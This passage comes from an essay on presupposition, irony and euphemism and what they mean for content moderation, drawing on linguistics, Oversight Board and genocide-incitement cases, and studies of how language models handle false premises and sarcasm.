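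Presuppositions depend on a trigger, unlike conversational implicatures. They are harder to distinguish from conventional implicatures, like the one in Grice's "therefore", because these also depend on particular words or constructions. Appositives (descriptions inserted after a name) also carry conventional implicatures. Someone who says "Ravel, a Spaniard, wrote Spanish-style music" implies that Ravel was a Spaniard. Ravel was French, so a speaker who knows this is misleading people, but is not lying, according to the encyclopedia's entry on implicature.

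The appositive also survives in a question, so projection doesn't distinguish it from a presupposition. The two differ in what the audience is supposed to know already. "Ravel was a Spaniard. Ravel, a Spaniard, wrote Spanish-style music" sounds repetitive because the appositive presents its content as new. "The treasurer used to take bribes, but he has stopped taking them" sounds fine because "stopped" calls for information that is already established. Not everyone separates the two this way, and the same entry counts "stop", "again" and "know" as triggers of conventional implicature.

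### Accommodation

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued in the 1970s that presupposing is something people do. In his view, speakers presuppose what they expect everyone in the conversation to accept already, which he called the common ground. But speakers often presuppose things their hearers have never heard. A colleague who says "Sorry I'm late, I had to take my daughter to the doctor" may be talking to people who didn't know she had a daughter. Those listeners just add that fact to what they know about her.

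Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, named this process accommodation. He compared a conversation to a baseball game, where the score determines which moves are correct. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and his walking there doesn't create a fourth ball. But a remark that requires a missing presupposition does create it, within certain limits, as long as nobody objects. This explains why "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children" sounds odd, since the first half has already established that Fred has children. The linguist Kai von Fintel, in *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?* (2006), says this adjustment happens "quietly and without fuss".

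In the example with three worlds, suppose a hearer who has ruled nothing out is told, "It wasn't the treasurer who stole the money." To make sense of this, she drops w₃, where there was no theft, and the denial then rules out w₁. Only w₂ is left, so she now believes that the secretary stole the money, although the speaker said only that the treasurer didn't.

Hedging may not protect the person discussed. Hearers of "Maybe Betty is trying to give up drinking" generally apply "maybe" only to her attempt, and take it as settled that she used to drink. The sentence could also mean that she may have a drinking habit and may be trying to give it up.

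Accommodation has limits. A person who hears "Wilma is pregnant, too" with no context will wonder who else is pregnant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a common observation that accommodation works only when the new information is not contentious or otherwise remarkable. If so, speakers can easily presuppose that someone has a daughter, but should have more trouble presupposing that someone committed a theft.

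### Are presupposed claims harder to challenge?

The philosophers Rae Langton and Caroline West used Lewis's rule to explain how pornography might subordinate and silence women. According to Heck's summary in *Pornography and Accommodation*, they argue that pornography presupposes misogynistic claims without stating them, and that its audience takes them in by accommodation.

If someone asserts that the treasurer took bribes, a hearer can say "No, he didn't." If someone asks whether the treasurer has stopped taking them, both "yes" and "no" concede that he used to. To dispute that he ever took bribes, the hearer has to change the subject from the question to its assumption, which may seem rude or pedantic. Under Lewis's rule, a hearer who stays silent lets the assumption into the common ground.

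But hearers do object, and Lewis's rule applies only when they don't. His examples of objections are "But France has three kings!" and "Whadda ya mean, 'even George'?" Linguists use "Hey, wait a minute" as a test for presupposition. A hearer can naturally reply to "It was the treasurer who stole the money" with "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know anyone had stolen any money." "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know it was the treasurer" would be an odd reply, because that was the speaker's point. Heck objects that Langton and West rely on too simple a model of accommodation, but still thinks that pornography influences people in a different way.

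The objection is stronger for conversation than for print. A reader can reject what a leaflet presupposes, but can't interrupt it, and other readers won't hear the disagreement. On social media, readers can disagree publicly by replying, but only people who read the replies will see it.

### The broken headlight

Elizabeth Loftus and Guido Zanni tested whether the presupposition in "the" affects what people report. *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes how they showed 100 students a short film of an accident involving several cars, then gave them a questionnaire with 22 items. Six of the questions were used to test this, three about things in the film and three about things that weren't in it. Half the students read these questions with "a", as in "Did you see a broken headlight?", and the other half read them with "the". For things that weren't in the film,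 15% of the answers to "the" questions were "yes", compared with 7% for "a".

Those students answered immediately, so they may just have been going along with the questioner. Loftus therefore ran further experiments in which the misleading question and the test were a week apart. In one, 150 students watched a car accident, and Loftus asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going when it passed the barn, although there was no barn. A week later, 17.3% of this group said they had seen one, compared with 2.7% of the others.

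To check whether the word "barn" alone could have confused the earlier students, Loftus divided another 150 students into three groups. One group answered questions that presupposed things missing from the film, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" Another answered direct questions about the same things, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" The third group answered neither. A week later, all three groups answered the direct questions. The first group answered "yes" 29.2% of the time, the second 15.6% and the third 8.4%. So mentioning the things raised false reports by about 7 percentage points, and presupposing them added nearly 14 more.

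These effects are large, but nobody had a stake in whether there was a barn, and Loftus hid the five false presuppositions among 40 other questions. The experiments therefore don't show that people would accept a presupposed theft as easily.

Thoma, Becker and Kißler (2023), in *Presuppositions are more persuasive than assertions if addressees accommodate them*, studied something closer to real persuasion. In three experiments in German, participants rated how persuasive they found short advertisements or political statements. Each message had a version with a trigger ("too", "again" or a verb like "know") and a version without one, and the preceding sentence either supported the presupposition or didn't. Presuppositions were more persuasive than assertions when readers had to accommodate them.

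Some theorists attribute this advantage to people paying little attention to presupposed content. But people read more slowly when the context doesn't support a presupposition, which Thoma and colleagues cite as evidence against a simple version of this view. Attention may also vary with the trigger. In *Recalling presupposed information*, Masia et al. (2023) found that people recalled presupposed content more accurately when it came from a verb like "stop" than from a definite description. They suggest that people may process definite descriptions less deeply.

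### False presuppositions in questions to language models

Language models face the same test as Loftus's subjects when a user asks a question that rests on a mistake. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 585 such questions about cancer. In one, a patient who had chemotherapy for breast cancer five years ago still has severe knee pain and asks, "When will this chemotherapy pain end?" The words "this chemotherapy pain" presuppose that chemotherapy is causing the pain, which may be wrong.

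The researchers had language models write questions based on 994 common myths, kept the questions whose false presuppositions the models then failed to correct, and had cancer physicians check them. In the first round of tests, the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, fully corrected 27.2% of the false presuppositions. In a later version of the study, Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and none corrected more than 43%. Because the questions were chosen to be hard for earlier models, these scores probably understate how well models do on ordinary questions.

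Newer models that reason before answering do somewhat better. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim. With reasoning switched on, models including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims, and between 37% and 70% for the most demanding requests. The tests date from December 2025, and companies have released stronger models since.

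It is easy to make a model flag more false presuppositions, but it then also flags true ones as false. Zhu and colleagues raised the correction rate on *Cancer-Myth* to 80% by improving the model's instructions. With those instructions, the model also reported false presuppositions in 41% of a set of questions that physicians had confirmed were sound.

In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found the same trade-off across several model families and traced it to fact-checking. They gave models presuppositions that were already written out, so the models only had to judge whether each was true. On simple factual questions, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 94% of the false presuppositions but also 24% of the true ones. On the cancer questions, it rejected 96% of the false and 69% of the true.

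False presuppositions are also fairly rare, which makes this problem worse. Wang and colleagues checked 100 real questions from users of a chatbot and found false presuppositions in about 13. Suppose 1,000 questions contain one presupposition each, 130 of them false, and the model makes errors at the same rates as it did on simple factual questions. It would reject about 122 false presuppositions and about 206 true ones, so most of its corrections would be mistaken. When Wang and colleagues weighted their own results by the 13% figure, simply answering the question was the best method.

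Small models may have information about false premises that they don't use when answering. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five of them on questions from a Reddit forum. He measured how often a model rated a question with a sound premise above one with a false premise, where guessing would score 0.5. Four of the models scored between 0.64 and 0.67, and the fifth scored 0.43. When told to check premises, a model challenged sound and false ones alike, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity scored between 0.69 and 0.73, and using one to decide when to check premises tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

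### How much can a machine check?

A program can find most triggers with a word list and a grammatical parser. That alone isn't much use, because "the" is a trigger and appears in almost any paragraph. The program would also have to write out what each trigger presupposes, and would sometimes get this wrong for sentences like the ones about Theo and Mullah Omar. This is still more manageable than finding conversational implicatures, because the words of the sentence supply most of the answer. The program can turn "Has the treasurer stopped taking bribes?" into "The treasurer used to take bribes", and then treat that like a stated accusation.

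It still has to find out whether the accusation is true. Some tests of language models avoid this problem by supplying the answer. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a judge model, which decides whether a chatbot has challenged a false presupposition. The judge model receives the user's question, the chatbot's response, a statement of the false presupposition, and the correct information. A moderator looking at a new post has neither the statement of the false presupposition nor the correct information.

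Many of the mistakes in these tests have no trigger. In another question from *Cancer-Myth*, the family of a melanoma patient plans regular skin checks to catch new problems early and asks how often to book them. The physicians point out that melanoma can also appear in places a dermatologist doesn't normally examine, such as the eyes. No word in the question presupposes otherwise, so a program that looked only for triggers would find nothing to correct.

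Whether a presupposition is new or harmful also depends on facts outside the sentence. If a court convicted the treasurer of bribery last year, "The treasurer has stopped taking bribes" reminds the club's members of something they already know. If nobody has ever accused him, the same sentence starts a rumour.

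## Irony, satire and the claim to be joking

Someone who asks whether the treasurer has stopped taking bribes presupposes that the treasurer used to take them, and usually believes it. An ironic speaker, by contrast, doesn't believe what he is saying. When Carla, the dispatcher, asks about the weather and Don, the truck driver in the blizzard, says it's lovely, he doesn't think it is.

### Three accounts of one remark

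For Grice, Don is flouting the maxim of Quality. He has said something obviously false, and he knows that Carla can see this, so he can't be trying to deceive her. He must want to convey some other claim, and the most obviously related one is the contradictory of what he said. This account treats irony as an ordinary conversational implicature, so irony needs no theory of its own. But the contradictory is only that the weather isn't lovely, which would also be true of a dull grey day, so Carla has to infer something more to reach "terrible".

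In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davis objects that the falsity need not be obvious to Carla. She can't see Don's weather, and "lovely" would have been a good answer to her question. She can't begin Grice's reasoning unless she already knows or suspects that there is a blizzard. Even then, it doesn't show that Don is being ironic. He could be speaking metaphorically about the atmosphere in the cab, meaning that he and his partner are getting on well.

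Ironic speakers don't always mean the opposite of what they say. Popa-Wyatt (2014), in *Pretence and Echo*, discusses a passenger asking a driver who always keeps his tank full, "Do you think we should stop for petrol?" The passenger is mocking the driver's caution, but a question has no opposite for the passenger to mean. Someone who remarks ironically that Tim Henman is not the most charismatic tennis player in the world is saying something true, and doesn't mean that he is the most charismatic.

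Grice found a remark that meets his conditions for irony but isn't ironic. Two people pass a car with a shattered window, and one says, "Look, that car has all its windows intact." The other is baffled. Grice concluded that irony must also express a hostile or critical attitude, such as contempt.

The echoic account makes this attitude central. In *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, Sperber and Wilson (1981) proposed that ironic speakers echo a thought they attribute to someone else, or to themselves in the past, and show what they think of it. Don might be echoing a forecast of clear skies, or Carla's hope that he would have an easy crossing. The remark about the car fails as irony because it echoes nothing. Wilson pointed out that it would work if the other person had just denied that people were dumping broken-down cars in the street.

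The account has trouble explaining irony when nobody has had the thought the speaker is supposed to be echoing. In one of Popa-Wyatt's examples, a fisherman watches a rusty old boat come into harbour and says, "Ah, the pride of the fleet!", though nobody has ever believed that of this boat. Defenders reply that a speaker can echo a general norm, such as that owners should keep their boats in good shape, or a thought that somebody might have. But if a possible thought is enough, almost any sentence echoes something. The account also denies that ironic speakers are mainly describing the world. That fits two people looking out at the rain better than it fits Don, whose dispatcher has asked him for information.

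Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argued in *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984) that an ironic speaker pretends to be a foolish person talking to an audience that doesn't know better, and expects the real audience to see through the pretence. Don is playing a driver silly enough to admire the weather in a blizzard. This explains the fisherman, who pretends to admire the boat, and also how other people can join in the pretence. If Mary says in a downpour that it's a lovely day for a picnic, Peter can answer, "Yes, I am so glad we decided to come."

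Pretence alone isn't enough for irony, since someone can pretend to assert that 2 + 2 = 5 without mocking anybody. Clark and Gerrig's account also doesn't explain how the hearer gets from the imaginary fool to the real target. Popa-Wyatt therefore combines pretence with echo. She argues that by pretending to hold one view, an ironic speaker echoes another that somebody holds or could hold.

The theories differ in what Carla needs to know. For Grice, she needs to know roughly what the weather is like. On the echoic account, she has to recognise whose thought Don is repeating, and on the pretence account, she has to know that he isn't the kind of driver who enjoys blizzards.

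### Sarcasm in e-mail

In speech, tone of voice often gives irony away. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), by Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues, tested what happens without it. In an experiment summarised by the business writer Mark Vickers, 30 pairs of students exchanged statements, half of them sarcastic and half serious, by e-mail or voice recording. Listeners told the sarcastic statements from the serious ones 73% of the time. E-mail readers did so 56% of the time, which the researchers considered no better than chance. The e-mail senders had expected about 78%, and the readers thought they had been right about 90% of the time.

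Kruger and colleagues attribute the senders' overconfidence to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective. People who write a sarcastic sentence "hear" it in a sarcastic voice and forget that the reader can't. According to Vickers, the overconfidence almost disappears if senders first read their message aloud in the wrong tone, such as a solemn tone for a sarcastic message.

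Writers can also use markers such as emoticons in place of tone of voice. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *You’re Joking*, Thompson and Filik (2016) concluded that an emoticon may mark sarcasm more efficiently than extra words. But many writers leave such markers out, and others add a winking face to statements they mean seriously.

The internet adage known as Poe's law comes from a 2005 forum debate on creationism. Nathan Poe wrote that, without a winking smiley or some other blatant sign of humour, somebody will always mistake a parody of a creationist for the real thing. People now apply the adage to extreme views in general, and also to the reverse case, in which readers may mistake a sincere extremist for a parodist.

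### Joking as cover

Suppose two people post the same hateful sentence about a minority, and both say that they were joking. One was parodying bigots and rejects the sentence, while the other believes it and calls it a joke to avoid the consequences. On the echoic account, the parodist repeats a thought to ridicule the people who hold it. The other poster ridicules only the minority. The target of the ridicule therefore distinguishes the two cases in principle, but both posters can claim the same target when challenged.

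Outsiders can usually only guess at the motives of the second kind of poster. The neo-Nazi website Daily Stormer is an exception because its instructions to writers leaked. HuffPost's *This Is The Daily Stormer's Playbook* (2017) describes the 17-page style guide and chat logs in which the site's system administrator told potential contributors to learn it. The site's stated aim is to spread nationalism and antisemitism "to the masses".

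The guide tells writers to keep the tone light. As The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) quotes it, "the unindoctrinated should not be able to tell if we are joking." HuffPost also quotes the author calling this "obviously a ploy" and adding that he really does want to gas Jews.

The jokes have other purposes besides deniability. HuffPost describes passages in the guide about using "naughty humor" to draw in uncommitted readers, and about dehumanising opponents until readers are ready to laugh at their deaths. The guide is strong evidence of what the people running this site intended, but it doesn't show that the method works or that everyone who posts offensive jokes has the same aim.

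A student at the University of California, Los Angeles, used the same defence, according to an NPR report published by Michigan Public (2021). He had posted racist and antisemitic memes and publicly supported the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. When another student objected to one of his tweets, he replied that he was using "post irony". He said it was a joke and that it was "telling" that anyone thought it was more than that, implying that the fault lay with the person who complained.

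A writer can cancel almost any statement by saying "I was joking" without contradicting themselves, so a moderator can only judge how plausible that claim is. The student's tweet alone provides little evidence for this judgment. His support for Fuentes is better evidence, but a moderator would have to look outside the tweet to find it.

### Opposite errors

One mistake a literal-content rule makes with irony is to remove satire and counter-speech, which often repeat hateful words to attack them. If a woman posts a racist message she received, to show people the abuse she gets, the rule would remove her post because it contains the same words the sender wrote.

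The rule also allows praise that the author means as contempt. If somebody comments "Another wonderful contribution to our community" under a report that an immigrant has robbed a shop, a filter based on a list of banned words would not flag it. Sometimes only one word is ironic. In an example that Popa-Wyatt takes from Wilson, a customer says that a bank clerk "helpfully" shut the door in her face. The rest of the sentence is sincere, and a program looking for hostile vocabulary would probably classify "helpfully" as praise for the clerk.

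Literal rules work better against people who use joking as cover, because the rules apply whether or not the writer claims to be joking. A slur on the Daily Stormer breaks a rule against slurs even if the tone is light. But if a platform exempts jokes to protect satire, people who mean what they post can claim the exemption too.

Facebook's hate speech policy used to have an exception for humour, which the company removed after a civil rights audit in 2020. It told the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews its moderation decisions, that defining what people find funny "was not operational" at its scale. It kept a narrower exception for satire, covering irony, exaggeration or mockery that aims to expose or criticise people, behaviour or opinions, but left this exception out of the rules it published for users.

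### The "Two Buttons" meme

The Oversight Board's *“Two buttons” meme* decision (2021) showed the weakness of this arrangement. The original meme is a cartoon of a sweating character who can't decide which of two red buttons to press. In December 2020 an American user posted a version with a Turkish flag in place of the character's face. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie", and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it". The user put a thinking-face emoji before the picture.

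The first moderator to review the comment thought it was hate speech, and the second thought it broke a rule against cruel and insensitive content. Facebook removed it on the second moderator's grounds. When the user appealed, Facebook decided that the hate speech rule was the right one, but didn't tell the user.

Facebook assessed the two buttons separately. It decided that the first, which denies the genocide, didn't break its rules because it did not directly attack Armenians. It decided that the second did break them, because it called Armenians criminals on the basis of their ethnicity and nationality. Users may repeat hate speech to condemn it, but only if they make that intention clear. Facebook argued that the sweating character could be condemning or embracing the two statements.

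A majority of the board disagreed and ordered Facebook to restore the comment. They looked at the meme as a whole. People generally use this cartoon to point out a contradiction between two options, not to support either. The flag showed whom the sweating character represented, and the majority also considered the Turkish government's position on the genocide. They concluded that the user was mocking that government for denying an atrocity while also justifying it. They took the emoji as further support because people often use it sarcastically.

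The minority thought the user might be endorsing the statements, and noted that the user had not properly explained the joke. They accepted that satire relies on ambiguity, but argued that it should be clear whether the target is the Turkish government or the Armenian people. The majority replied that satire is less effective if satirists have to state what they mean.

The majority's reading is more convincing. Somebody who sincerely believed both statements would have little reason to show their own side sweating over the choice between them. The echoic account also describes the meme well, since the user attributes both statements to a government and ridicules it for making them. Grice's account suggests reversing each statement separately, which gives a defence of the Armenians but misses the point that the statements contradict each other. The minority has a point about the rule, which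 let Facebook remove a post if the user's intention was unclear. The majority needed to know the meme and some Turkish and Armenian history to find the intention clear.

The board also asked whether moderators had the time and resources to find out such things. It recommended giving them access to Facebook's local teams and enough time to consult those teams. It also told Facebook to publish the satire exception, and the company agreed, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Will Clarify Its ‘Satire Exception’ for Moderating Content*. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* reports that Facebook's parent company also promised to let users say in an appeal that an exception covers their post. This gives moderators more information, but the student with his "post irony" could also claim the satire exception.

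### Can language models detect sarcasm?

Language models contain a great deal of information about memes and history, so they might supply some of the background knowledge that moderators lack. *RAM-SD* (2026) describes large language models as the state of the art in sarcasm detection, but notes that their answers depend on how the instructions are worded and that they have trouble with cultural nuance.

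Openly available models have had modest scores at detecting sarcasm. *Evaluating Open-Source Vision-Language Models for Multimodal Sarcasm Detection* (2025) tested models that process both pictures and text, without training them for the task. The best accuracy on the SarcNet dataset was 67%, reached by both Google's Gemma 3 and an older model, InstructBLIP. Gemma 3 scored 73% on a second dataset. Five combinations of model and instructions scored exactly 43% on SarcNet, which suggests that those models were giving the same answer to nearly every example.

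Models also detect sarcasm better when they are given audio of the speaker. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) used separate models to process the words, sound and video of recorded speech, then combined the results. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged items that were sarcastic) with recall (the share of sarcastic items the system found).

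| What the system received | F1, Chinese dataset (MCSD) | F1, English dataset (MUStARD++) |
|---|---|---|
| Words, sound and video | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| Words and sound | 73.5 | 70.3 |
| Sound and video | 71.5 | 71.2 |
| Words and video | 67.4 | 64.6 |

Removing the audio lowered scores by 7.3 points on the Chinese dataset and 8.7 on the English one, while removing the text lowered them by only 3.2 and 2.1. The audio also contains the words, so this doesn't prove that tone matters more than wording, but it fits what Kruger and colleagues found in people.

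Text-only tests often remove the conversation as well. *Small Wins Big* (2026) tested whether four open models could label sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, as "Sarcastic" or "Non-Sarcastic". The models saw one sentence at a time, without the speaker or the preceding remark. A person shown only "The weather's lovely" would also have to guess whether it was sarcastic.

Companies have since released much stronger models than those tested, and a moderator can give a model the whole thread. Better sarcasm detection would help with the "wonderful contribution" comment, where recognising the sarcasm reveals the contempt. It would help less with the "Two Buttons" meme, because the label "sarcastic" doesn't identify the target, which the board's members disagreed about.

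## Euphemism

A euphemism can change what an expression means, because people who keep using a mild phrase for something unpleasant eventually hear the phrase as a name for that thing. By contrast, "lovely" kept its usual meaning when Don used it to describe the blizzard.

People use euphemisms for at least four purposes, which differ in whom the speaker wants to understand.

| Purpose | Example | Who is meant to understand |
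|---|---|---|
| Politeness | "Restroom" for a toilet | Everyone |
| Softening | "Downsizing" for layoffs | Everyone, though preferably without getting angry |
| Official concealment | "Special treatment" for killing | The officials involved, but not outsiders |
| Avoiding a filter | An everyday word for a drug | Human readers, but not the program |

The last row includes algospeak, the substitutes that social media users choose to get past automated moderation. One expression can serve several purposes. An officer who calls bombing "servicing the target" may be sparing his own feelings, and he may also hope that some listeners won't picture the bombing.

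### From hint to meaning

Many euphemisms probably begin as implicatures. The first employees who heard "We're letting you go" had to work out that they were losing their jobs, since they hadn't asked to leave. English speakers no longer need to do this, because "let go" now also means "dismiss".

The euphemism "let go" fails the tests that identified Barb's "I have to work" as an implicature. A speaker can't cancel the dismissal, because "The firm let her go last week, but she still has her job there" is a contradiction. "The firm didn't let her go" denies the dismissal, just as negation denies anything else a sentence states. Rewording the sentence also loses the euphemism, since "The firm allowed her to leave" could mean that she got the afternoon off.

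A dictionary can therefore list "let go" in the sense of "dismiss", but it could not list "I have to work" in the sense of "I'm not coming to Paul's party". The ordinary meaning of a euphemism usually remains in use, as in "the kidnappers let her go", so a program with the dictionary still has to choose between the two senses.

Outsiders usually understand a euphemism, unlike an in-group code. Anyone who has worked in an English-speaking office knows that "let go" means "dismissed". The difference is one of degree, because a phrase that officials invent to conceal something starts as a code and becomes an ordinary euphemism if enough people learn it.

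### The euphemism treadmill

Euphemisms often stop sounding polite over time. "Toilet" once referred to dressing and washing, then became a polite word for a place that people preferred not to name. Many Americans now find it too blunt and say "bathroom" or "restroom". In the 1990s the psychologist Steven Pinker named this cycle the euphemism treadmill. He argued that people's attitudes attach to the concept, not the word. If they look down on something, a new name for it will sound neutral for a while, then take on the tone of the old one, and they will look for another.

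Terms for intellectual disability have turned into insults and been replaced more than once. American psychologists in the early twentieth century used "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" as technical terms for degrees of disability. All three became insults, and "mentally retarded", which had sounded kinder, later became one too. In 2010 Congress passed Rosa's Law, which replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability" in several federal statutes.

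Some euphemisms hardly wear out. English speakers have said "passed away" for centuries, and it still sounds gentle. This is compatible with Pinker's explanation, since people may fear death but don't usually despise the dead. He also expected names for minorities to stop changing once other people respected those minorities.

The cycle causes two kinds of error in a fixed list of banned words. The list misses each new term until somebody adds it, and it still flags old ones in medical records, history books and complaints about the words themselves. Adding a new term may do more harm than good if it is also an everyday expression. A platform can ban "moron" with limited damage, but a ban on "special" would remove many harmless messages, such as birthday greetings.

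### "Special treatment"

Nazi officials used *Sonderbehandlung*, "special treatment", for killing. The term became prominent during the murder of disabled people in the Aktion T4 programme, and the SS kept using it, often shortened to "S.B.", during the Holocaust. The phrase could literally mean almost anything, but its real meaning became widely known within the SS.

In January 1943 the head of the SS, Heinrich Himmler, asked the statistician Richard Korherr for a report on what the regime called the final solution of the Jewish question. Korherr submitted it in March, and in April Himmler had him remove the phrase "special treatment" from the passage about Jews in occupied Poland. In the new wording, 1,274,166 people had been *durchgeschleust*, or "guided through", the camps of the General Government, and another 145,301 through those of the Warthegau, a region Germany had annexed.

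Himmler wanted to replace "special treatment" with something vaguer because its meaning had become too clear. The phrase had not started to sound rude, so Pinker's treadmill doesn't quite describe this change. A list of suspicious phrases compiled in March 1943 would have missed the April version of the sentence, although both versions gave the same number of victims.

That number helps to show what "guided through" meant. In January 1943 the SS officer Hermann Höfle sent a radio message, intercepted by British codebreakers, that listed arrivals at four camps identified only by initials. His total up to the end of 1942 was the same, 1,274,166. Historians identify three of the camps as Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, where the SS killed nearly everyone on arrival. A reader who had only Korherr's sentence could suspect what "guided through" meant, but needed other documents to establish it.

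### "Work"

During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, some people used *gukora*, the ordinary Kinyarwanda verb for "to work", to mean killing members of the Tutsi minority. The ICTR, the United Nations tribunal that tried leading suspects, listed both senses in the glossary to a 2003 judgment, noting that the word "sometimes" referred to killing Tutsi.

On 19 April 1994 the interim president, Théodore Sindikubwabo, spoke at the installation of a new prefect in Butare, a southern region that had been relatively calm. He called several times on the people of Butare to "work". Massacres spread through the region the next day. A witness at a later trial said that "work" had become a synonym for killing, and that people on their way to kill Tutsi would say they were going to work. In another case the tribunal found that the speeches by the president and the prime minister at the ceremony had urged listeners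 to kill Tutsi.

The witness described the word as taking on its new meaning after the speech, so what people said on their way to the killings is weaker evidence of what the crowd understood the day before. To establish what the crowd understood, a court needs to know how people were already using the word, what else the president said, and what had been happening in the rest of the country.

A court also needs proof that the accused used the word. In *The Prosecutor v. Simon Bikindi* (2008), prosecutors alleged that a popular singer had urged people to "work", meaning to exterminate Tutsi, at two political meetings in early 1994. The tribunal rejected both allegations without having to decide what the word meant. Witnesses said Bikindi attended one meeting but didn't report what he said there, and the prosecution offered no evidence about the other. The tribunal did find that he had encouraged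 violence against Tutsi at a different meeting, in 1993.

### What listeners would have understood

The most detailed reasoning about veiled language in Rwanda comes from a Canadian deportation case. On 22 November 1992, Léon Mugesera, a politician from the hard-line Hutu party then led by Rwanda's president, spoke to about 1,000 people at a party meeting. He later settled in Canada, which tried to deport him for incitement. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the deportation order in *Mugesera v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (2005).

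Much of the speech was openly violent. Mugesera told the crowd that anyone whose neck they did not cut would cut theirs. But incitement to genocide must target an identifiable group, and the most important evidence of that was a passage that mentioned neither Tutsi nor killing. He described telling a member of an opposition party that it had been a mistake to let "you" leave in 1959, that the man's home was in Ethiopia, and that "we will send you by the Nyabarongo so you can get there quickly."

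Mugesera said he had only been suggesting that Tutsi return to Ethiopia, as Ethiopian Jews had gone to Israel. Pierre Duquette, the member of the immigration appeal board whose findings the Supreme Court accepted, rejected this by combining several facts:

- Most of the people who went into exile in 1959 were Tutsi, and Rwandan schools taught that the Tutsi had come from Ethiopia. "You" therefore meant the Tutsi.
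- The Nyabarongo is a river, but boats can't travel along it, so Mugesera wasn't describing a voyage home.
- In earlier massacres, killers had thrown the bodies of Tutsi into that river.
- If letting the Tutsi leave had been the mistake, expelling them again could hardly be the remedy.

Duquette found each element inconclusive by itself, but together they amounted to a call for murder. The quoted words contain none of these facts, so a listener from Montreal might have heard only a rude remark about emigration.

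That difference between audiences decided a point of law. The Federal Court of Appeal had ruled in Mugesera's favour after asking how an abstract "reasonable listener" would understand the speech. The Supreme Court held that this was an error, because the judges should have considered the people he was addressing. Incitement to genocide must be direct, and the court said that innuendo and obscure language were not enough. But it measured directness by whether the intended audience would have understood immediately, so a euphemism that the whole crowd knows can be as direct as the word it replaces.

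The test can also exclude far-fetched readings, including innocent ones. Mugesera claimed that he was only asking for donations to buy weapons for the government in one passage about cutting necks. Duquette thought this reading too subtle for the audience. The same objection should apply to a prosecutor who proposes an equally subtle violent reading.

Judging a speech by how its audience understood it risks hindsight, because everyone involved in the case knew about the 1994 genocide. The Supreme Court warned that the genocide could not establish the character of a speech given in 1992. It relied on what the speaker and crowd already knew, including the killing of 348 Tutsi within 48 hours in October 1990 in Kibilira, a commune near where he spoke. The Court did not require proof that the speech had led anyone to kill. Because this was a deportation case, the government had to prove incitement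 only on the balance of probabilities.

In 2007, the Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges held that a message can be direct incitement even if it would seem ambiguous to another audience. If it remains ambiguous even in context, however, a court can't find direct incitement beyond reasonable doubt. The judges added that a conviction doesn't require violence to follow a speech, but such violence can indicate how listeners understood it. The ruling is excerpted in *Direct incitement*, a page of case law from the tribunal's successor, the IRMCT.

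### "Remigration"

Researchers have long used "remigration" for the return of migrants to the countries they came from, including those who go home to retire. Far-right activists in Europe have made it a political demand, and Germans disagree about whom it covers and how much force it involves.

The far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) defines "remigration" as lawful measures and incentives to return foreigners who are legally required to leave. Critics think the party uses it to mean something much broader. A jury of mostly linguists chose it as Germany's "non-word of the year" for 2023, calling it a euphemism for forced expulsion and even mass deportation of people with a migration background. The word itself doesn't settle the dispute, because it doesn't specify who would leave or whether they would have a choice.

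Some people who use the term "remigration" have been more specific. Martin Sellner, an Austrian activist in the Identitarian movement, has published a "remigration concept", which Germany's Federal Administrative Court considered in June 2025 while reviewing a ban on the publisher of the magazine *Compact*. According to the court's press release (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2025), the concept covers people "who cannot or will not assimilate", including German citizens with a migration background, and would have the state pressure them to move to their countries of origin, in particular through a policy of "de-Islamisation". The court held that the concept violates human dignity and the principle of democracy, at least where it distinguishes between citizens by background, because it treats some of them as second-class.

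The court then had to decide whether the magazine shared this view. *Compact* had given Sellner a great deal of space for years without distancing itself from him, and had called him "our hero". At the hearing the publisher played this down, but the judges dismissed its explanations as a tactic.

The judges lifted the ban anyway. The government can ban an association on this ground only if unconstitutional aims shape its character as a whole, and they found that *Compact* did not meet that threshold. Many of the statements the interior ministry had cited could also be read as exaggerated but lawful criticism of migration policy. According to one of the ruling's official headnotes, which Becker reprints in a 2026 case note, authorities and courts considering such a ban must assume that an ambiguous statement has the meaning that freedom of expression still protects.

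This rule can lead to a different result from the Canadian one. Suppose most of *Compact*'s readers took an article as a demand to expel citizens, but its wording and context also allowed a lawful reading. A court that asked only how the audience would understand the article could count it against the publisher, while a court applying the German rule would have to adopt the lawful reading. The German rule protects people who mean no more than they say, but it also rewards writers who make sure a lawful reading is available.

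Germany's domestic intelligence service had raised a related objection in May 2025, when it classified the AfD as a confirmed right-wing extremist organisation. It argued that the party defines the German people by ancestry and doesn't regard some citizens with a migration background as equal members. The service suspended the classification within days, after the party sued.

Neither the court nor the intelligence service found that "remigration" always means expelling citizens. A moderator who assumed it did would also remove migration research and articles criticising Sellner. A speaker's statements about who should leave are stronger evidence of what they mean, but these are usually in another text.

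### Inferring the hidden meaning from the surrounding words

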